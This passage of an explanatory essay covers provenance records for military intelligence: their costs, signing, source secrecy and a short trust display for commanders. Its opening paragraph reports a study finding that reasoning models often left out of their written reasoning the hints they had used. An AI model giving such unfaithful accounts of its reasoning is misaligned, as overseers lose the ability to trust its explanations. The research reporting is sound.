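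A model's explanation of its own reasoning has the same weakness. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions. In cases where the model had evidently used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may disclose more, but their explanations are still outputs that can be wrong. A log kept by the surrounding software would have listed the hint among the inputs every time.

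### What the records cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost. The threat map issues 2,400 items a day. If each item's record is 20 kilobytes, a year of records takes less than 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Keeping two 5-megabyte images for every item adds about 9 terabytes a year, which fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Continuous video would cost much more to store, so the headquarters might keep only the frames that led to an entry.

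Signing takes more effort, because each signature requires computation and sometimes a call to an online service. C2PA has advised creating manifests as rarely as possible, at significant events such as a file's creation or export. A map that refreshes every five minutes has no obvious such event. A sensible choice would be to sign an entry when a person or another program uses it, for example when the route planner reads the battery's position.

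Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full record leads to the lorry driver, and a leak could get him killed. C2PA's standard lets an editor remove a statement from the record as long as the record declares the removal. This protects the driver but also removes what the analyst needs to spot an echo. The office that protects sources could instead give every report from the same origin a shared random code, so an analyst could tell that two reports have one origin without learning who it is. This works only if somebody notices that two agencies are using the same driver under different cover names.

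Old databases may have no field for a link to a source. The organisation can keep the record in a separate store, which C2PA supports for formats that can't hold an embedded record, such as some text files. The old database must still give each entry a stable number and keep its earlier versions, or the links will lead to the wrong entry or version. The organisation can honestly mark entries that predate the new store only as "origin unknown". If 80% of a target database carries that notice, planners will learn to ignore it, so somebody would have to research the origins of the most important entries first.

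A complete trail can also be too long to use. A morning summary that draws on 40 reports, each with five recorded steps, has a trail of 200 steps. At 30 seconds a step, reading it takes 100 minutes, and a commander with four minutes would get through only eight steps.

### Three facts for the commander

The commander doesn't need the whole trail, only the facts in it that should change how far he trusts the claim. A short display could give the age of the evidence, the number of independent origins and the last time a person checked the original:

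> The bridge is closed.
> Evidence from Monday 18:00 (13 hours old). Independent origins: 1. Last human check of the original: none.

Software could fill this in from the derivation links, but the headquarters has to choose the rules carefully. The age should run from the sergeant's interview, not the 05:30 summary. Only the original sources at the end of the trail count as origins, so a report and its summary count as one. The duty officer's edit at 06:40 doesn't count as a check, because he compared the sentence with the summary and never opened the Turkish report.

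The display can also mislead the commander if the software misses the link between a report and its summary. It will then show two independent origins, and he will trust the repeated information more than he would have without the display. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only provenance results that the software can confirm with high confidence, and that investigators get access to the weaker signals. By that standard, the commander's display would show "independence not established" unless the software had traced each report to a separate original.

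There seem to be no published trials of a display like this for military or intelligence staff. The nearest evidence is from the medical trials, where reliability cues helped physicians but citations seemed to make wrong answers more persuasive.

A test of how officers handle circular reporting would be fairly easy to run, because the correct probabilities can be calculated. Researchers could give officers a series of claims that start at 20%, each followed by two reports of known strength, and ask for a probability. The right answer would be 80% in the half of cases where the second report is independent, and 50% in the half where it is a machine summary of the first. One group would see the display, another would have the full trail to search, and a third would have neither. The display should be wrong in a few cases, to test whether officers who have come to rely on it still open the original.
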